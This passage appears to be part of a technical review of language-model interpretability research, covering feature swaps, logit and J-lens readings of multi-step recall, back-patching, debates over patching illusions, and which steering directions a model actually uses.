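Lindsey and colleagues also asked for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an antonym), the operand (*small*) and the language, and exchanged each group in turn:

- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in all three languages. In English, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the study, it answered *little* instead of *large*.
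- Replacing the features for *small* with features for *hot*, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of *hot* in each language.
- Replacing the features for the language changed only the language of the answer.

The model does more than add three independent parts, although the process looks like that kind of arithmetic. The antonym features act partly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graphs cannot show because they keep attention fixed. The synonym operation is also not the antonym operation with its sign reversed. The directions that activate the two groups of features all have positive dot products with one another, and the directions the features write are at most slightly opposed. The exchange also required about six times the synonym features' normal activation.

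The graphs may help explain why the logit lens shows an English antonym in Llama 3 before a Spanish one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for *large* work in several languages but connect most strongly to English words. If Llama 3 is similar, the logit lens may display a language-neutral concept as an English word.

These examples were selected from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams are simplified.

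#### Repeating the test on Gemma

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, repeated the Dallas test on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. The model answered correctly for 25 of 46 American cities and 30 of 51 cities elsewhere. Most of its wrong answers gave the middle term, such as *Florida* when the question was about Tampa, which suggests that the model forms that term.

They read the hidden states with both the logit lens and the J-lens, which estimates how a hidden state affects the tokens at its own and later positions. At the name of an American city, the J-lens ranked the city's U.S. state among its top five words from about layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from about layer 22. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 work that introduced the J-lens, gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out 3² − 2 silently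 while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-lens shows *nine* in the middle layers and *seven* later. The model may therefore represent a middle term that the logit lens misses, which weakens the evidence for Khandelwal and Pavlick's direct route.

Zahedi and colleagues replaced Texas with California by removing the component of the model's internal state for Dallas along the J-lens direction for *Texas* and adding four times as much along the direction for *California*. At the best layer, swaps like this made the model answer with the new capital for 92% of 40 American pairs and 98% of the pairs from other countries, while random changes never did. Swapping cities, such as Dallas and Oakland, worked less often (65% and 85%), so the model seems to depend more on the state or country than on the city.

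The results for cities outside the United States show why a lens reading alone is not enough to infer a direct route from city to capital. At the last token of these prompts, the J-lens showed the capital no later than the country in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorised a link from each city to the capital. But changing the country at the city's name still changed almost every answer. The intervention is stronger than anything in the normal run, so the model may also have a memorised link, but the model can clearly get from the country to the capital.

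A related experiment in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) changed the intermediate step in a model that reads images. The model saw the Canadian flag and had to name the country's capital and its province. After the researchers edited the components related to the country, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same type of edit failed when the question asked for the capital's airport code.

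### When the middle term comes too late

The order of the layers matters for two-step questions. A vector that turns the representation of a person into that of their spouse doesn't help if the model adds it before identifying the person. The model also can't go back to an earlier layer for the second fact.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024, *Hopping Too Late*) tested this on six Llama and Pythia models with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The middle step is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To avoid shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could still answer when part of the prompt was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They compared correct answers with wrong answers to questions where the model knew both facts separately.

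They read the states with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model continue the text. That prompt contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, so the model tended to name and describe whatever the inserted state represented. Unlike the logit lens, this method can return a full name.

Among correctly answered prompts, the state at *Imagine* yielded John Lennon, or the equivalent middle term in other prompts, in 46 to 75% of cases, usually in the early layers. The state at the end of the prompt yielded the answer in 71 to 86% of cases, usually in later layers. Blocking attention between these two positions and reading the states at the final position showed that the information moves mostly in the middle layers.

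If the second step starts too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching, which means copying a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and rerunning the model from there, so that the state passes through some layers twice. The table shows the average layer at which the middle term first became readable at the end of the first step, and the share of failures that back-patching could correct from that position or from the last token.

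| Model (layers) | Middle term, correct answers | Middle term, failures | Corrected from first step | Corrected from last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

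In four of the six models, the middle term appeared later when the model failed than when it succeeded, but the difference was large only in Llama 3 8B. In the other two models, it appeared earlier in the failures. A late middle term at this position can't explain most failures by itself. In the Llama models, back-patching worked slightly better from the last token, which suggests that the second step fails more often than the first.

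The correction rates are upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 combinations, so some successes may be luck. They do not present back-patching as a practical method. Still, back-patching adds no parameters or training, so the weights must already contain what is needed for the answers it recovers.

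*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order in a model trained on two-step questions. At the word for the first relation, the logit lens gives the middle term a high probability by layer 5, before the second step begins.

In longer chains, the answer can become readable before any of the middle terms. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four steps. In Llama 3's two-step questions, the middle term became readable at the subject around layer 5, and the answer at the last token around layer 10. In its four-step questions, the answer became readable around layer 4, before the first middle term, which became readable between layers 5 and 6.

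An answer that appears this early can't have come from four steps carried out in order. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention later selects among them. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly at every step but did not apply Biran and colleagues' filter for shortcuts, so some of these early answers may be guesses from the wording of the question. In either case, finding a middle term in the hidden states does not show that the model derived its answer from it.

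## How can one tell that a composed vector is used and not merely readable?

As with middle terms, finding a composed vector in a model's states doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers can test for use in four ways, each more demanding than the one before:

| Test | What researchers have to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | They can decode the vector from the model's states | Later layers may ignore it |
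| Inserting | Adding it changes the output to the predicted answer | The model may reach that answer by a route it never normally takes |
| Removing | Taking it out of an ordinary run destroys that answer and little else | The removal may itself create an unnatural state, or a backup may hide the loss |
| Tracing | Some parts of the model write the vector and later parts read it | The finding may hold only for the prompts tested |

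An ablation experiment needs a control, because removing a large part of a model ruins many answers for reasons unrelated to the mechanism being tested. As a control, Merullo and colleagues showed that models without their late FFNs could still copy capital cities from the prompt.

To trace a composed vector, researchers also have to show that the model writes the parts separately and that a later step depends on their sum. The small transformer that Exoo and colleagues trained to add numbers meets both conditions, because attention writes two vectors and the FFN needs only their sum.

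### Directions that work without being used

An inserted vector can produce the predicted answer even if the model never uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden numbers and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The network returns its input, and the signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0.

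To patch a direction, one measures how far the state extends along it in one run and sets the state in another run to the same value along that direction. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching h₃ changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), so the output becomes 5, as expected. Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead changes the state to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two runs differ along the diagonal only because of h₁, which has no effect on the output, but the patch turns part of that difference into a change in h₂. This activates a pathway that is dormant in every ordinary run.

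Removing a direction can mislead in the same way. Removing the diagonal direction from (1, 0, 1) gives (½, −½, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, as if the network had depended on that direction. But setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero leaves the output at 1. It therefore helps to compare the effect of changing a direction with the effect of changing the whole component that contains it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. In their prompts, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should answer *Mary*. Earlier research had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name.

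The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that makes the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. DAS trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin between the two names' scores and how often the model then gave the other name. A reduction of 100% means that the margin disappeared on average.

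| What they patched | Reduction of margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside the layer 8 FFN | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction inside that FFN | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the FFN's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction computed from the later heads' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching one direction inside the FFN removes almost half of the margin, even though patching the whole FFN doesn't reduce it. This is possible because the FFN reduces 3,072 internal numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no influence on its output.

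The evidence is much better for the directions in the residual stream, which lie between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. The researchers also found the direction in the last row without training it on the model's answers, by computing which change would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. This comes close to a successful trace, although the signal is a single yes-or-no feature and not a sum of concepts.

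#### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the FFN result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and consider such effects to be facts about how a network represents information. Several of them had developed DAS.

They also argue that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and that a margin can halve without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already replied that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three shifts of this size would change it. The model's average margin corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. The patch reduces these odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is a considerable shift even if the answer usually stays the same.

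Another objection concerns the check in the third row of the table, which discards the part of a direction that the next step ignores and then patches along the rest. Wu and colleagues apply it to h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject a faithful direction. But Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining vector to length 1, which brings the output back to 5. The diagonal direction also gives 5, because only one direction can affect the output when a network has a single output. So the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which is a different failure from the one Wu and colleagues describe.

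Their objection to another experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that passes this test may only encode "give the other answer". A relation vector should therefore work on words that were not used to find it, as Merullo and colleagues' transplanted FFN vectors did.

### States the model would never produce

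Combining vectors from ordinary runs can still produce an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for almost any shape of the natural region, this kind of mixing will sometimes produce a state outside it.

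Grant and colleagues also found such departures in practice, including in a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, where adding an average difference swapped the labels that show which country belongs to which person. They stress that this doesn't make the original conclusion wrong. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a hidden pathway.

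In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B to tell these cases apart. The pathways stayed inactive on all ordinary test prompts. Switching them off after an intervention showed whether its success had depended on them.

In a task where the model chooses between *he* and *she*, two measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46), so these successes did not tend to come from the most unnatural states. The researchers also tested later layers by forcing each neuron back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output and measuring how much of the model's preference for its answer remained. This test identified the misleading successes well (0.82 to 1.00) when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range,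 but it was unreliable in the three larger models (0.39 to 0.70) when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

Training a direction to produce an effect makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on modified models with pathways that visibly affected individual neurons, and 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a verb agreement task relied on such neurons, but only when DAS was prevented from using the main directions at that point in the model.

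This problem probably has less effect on the FFN transplants and the swaps of multi-token concepts such as *South Korea*, because the researchers did not train those vectors to produce particular answers. But adding the same FFN output in six consecutive layers may still have put GPT-2 Medium into states it would never reach by itself.

### Fitting answers with a regression

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, argue that models solve tasks such as naming capitals or opposites by vector algebra. They gave six open models prompts with five solved examples and a question. They then reduced the hidden states to their 30 principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. For each layer and component, they fitted

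a = αq + βs + γ,

where q, s and a are the positions along that component of the states at the question word, the separator and the answer word. The numbers α, β and γ are the same for all 1,000 examples.

The fit is very good. For each model and task, the researchers averaged the three highest R² values. The average was at least 0.85 in 33 of 36 cases, and at most 0.02 after they shuffled the answers.

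However, the answers in this regression come from the solved examples. If the prompt pairs *hot* with *cold*, the state at *cold* represents that word because the model has just read it. A good fit therefore doesn't show how the model produces an answer that isn't in the prompt.

The fit may also have little to do with the words. Suppose a component only reflects which of the five examples a token belongs to, so that q, s and a are all 1 in the first example, 2 in the second, and so on. Then a = q fits perfectly, whatever the words mean, and shuffling the answers across all examples would still destroy the fit. Something shared by all tokens of one prompt, such as its mix of words, could have the same effect.

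In another control, Lee and Vijayan replaced each answer with a "Q", an "A" or a line break from the same prompt, and R² fell below 0.1. This makes it less likely that the fit depends only on what a whole prompt has in common. The fit could still depend on position, because the substitute may come from a different example and is a different kind of token. A better control would swap answers only between examples in the same place in different prompts. In GPT-J, R² lies between 0.95 and 0.98 for all six tasks, from opposites to athletes' sports, but other methods found large differences between relations in the same model. The regression may therefore be measuring something that all these prompts share.

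#### Changed to what?

Lee and Vijayan also intervened on the state at the last separator, from which the model produces its own answer. In five consecutive layers, they doubled the state's components along the three best-fitting directions. For comparison, they made changes of the same size along the three worst-fitting directions. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose answer changed, with results for the best-fitting directions first.

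| Model | Person to sport | Country to capital | Product to company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 100 / 10 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 16 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 100 / 9 | 96 / 8 | 100 / 18 |
| GPT-J | 98 / 12 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70 / 2 | 72 / 0 | 9 / 6 |

The models are clearly sensitive to most of these directions, but this test counts any change in the answer as a success, whereas the insertion test requires the predicted answer. An intervention would therefore succeed even if it only disrupted the model or made it replace *Warsaw* with a meaningless word. If the equation describes the computation, changing the coordinates of *Poland* to those of *China* should produce *Beijing*, which would be a much stronger result.

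Gemma 3 hardly reacts on the task of matching products with companies (9% against 6%), even though R² was 0.89. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee any influence on the answer. The study shows that the states follow a regular pattern and that the models are somewhat sensitive to the directions involved, but not that the models use the equation.

### Representing a task and performing it

A vector may represent a concept well without causing the model's answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared vectors that represent concepts well with vectors that cause the answers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven tasks, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals, and presented each in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions.

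Each attention head received two scores. The first was the causal score that Todd and colleagues used to choose the heads for function vectors. The second measured whether a head gives similar outputs for the same task in different formats. No head ranked in the top five on both scores in any model, and at most four heads in any model ranked in the top twenty on both.

The heads with high causal scores were sensitive to format. For the same task, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a theory that gives each task a single vector, like that of Bu and colleagues, is incomplete. A model may have one vector for "opposite in an open-ended prompt" and another for "opposite in multiple choice".

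The next experiment used prompts that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and asked about *salty*. In Llama 3.1 70B, adding the function vector for opposites built from English examples raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points. The opposites vector built from French examples instead promoted pieces of French words, and the one built from multiple-choice examples promoted an opening bracket. Vectors built from the format-independent heads raised the probability of *sweet* by 35 to 54 points, whichever format the examples used.

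The format-independent vectors can also influence the output, but they had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task. They seem to strengthen a task already present in the prompt, while function vectors can start one. Whether a vector passes the insertion test therefore depends on the prompt researchers insert it into.

The researchers also patched head outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. None of the five best format-independent heads was among the five with the strongest effects. The researchers suggest that the format-independent heads might detect a task that other heads carry out, or that they might be a backup. Earlier studies found that models can compensate for missing parts. If these heads are a backup, removing them from an ordinary run would change little, and removing the main heads might do less damage than expected because the backup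 could take over.

### What gives a direction its influence?

Shafran and Geva's *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (October 2026) gives a more general account of why some readable directions have little effect. It defines a vector r that is 1 for tokens that express a concept and 0 for all others. The concept's expression is then r · p, the total probability of those tokens, where p is the vector of token probabilities.

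Adding a small vector v to a hidden state h changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits. Softmax turns this into a change in each token's probability:

Δp_t ≈ p_t [(Jv)_t − average of Jv],

where the average weights every token by its probability. A token gains only if its logit rises by more than this average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Jv, which is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

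change in expression ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv).

The subscript p means that likely tokens count for more. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how strongly the direction affects the output. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context, and it is low when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. Alignment is whether the change favours the concept's tokens over other tokens.

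The toy model with *king*, *man*, *queen* and *woman* illustrates this. In the state for *king*, the two female words have a combined probability of 11.9%, which gives a responsiveness of 0.32. The female direction (0, −1) has a capacity of 0.65 and an alignment of 1, so the product of the three values is 0.21. Adding a tenth of this direction should therefore raise the probability of a female word by about 2.1 percentage points, and the exact increase is 2.3. The royalty direction (1, 0) has a capacity of 0.44, but its alignment with femaleness is zero, so adding a little of it leaves the combined probability of the female words unchanged.

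The formula is an approximation for small changes, so the researchers tested larger ones. They used 50 concepts, 16,000 passages of web text and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they added a steering vector and compared its effect when each factor was high with its effect when that factor was low. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the vector could make its own concept less likely.

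Capacity, which is how sensitive a model is to changes along a direction, explains part of the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In these models, most of the sensitivity to changes in a hidden state is concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of the total. Ordinary linear probes are fitted without taking this into account. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the probes' directions steered the models 17 to 118% better.

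Alignment is a problem for any fixed vector because the most effective direction for a concept varies greatly between texts. The researchers computed this direction in different texts and found that, in most of the models, the cosine similarity between the directions stayed below 0.2 even in late layers. The best direction from one text, when applied to another, kept at most 40% of the alignment of that text's own best direction.

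The effect of adding a vector also depends on where in the text it is added. In one example, the prompt says that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. Adding a vector for green at the word *green* had an estimated effect on the answer 3.2 times as large as adding it at the end of the prompt, mainly because its alignment was 0.88 at *green* and only 0.14 at the end. A vector that fails at one position or in one prompt may therefore work elsewhere, so a single failed insertion is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.
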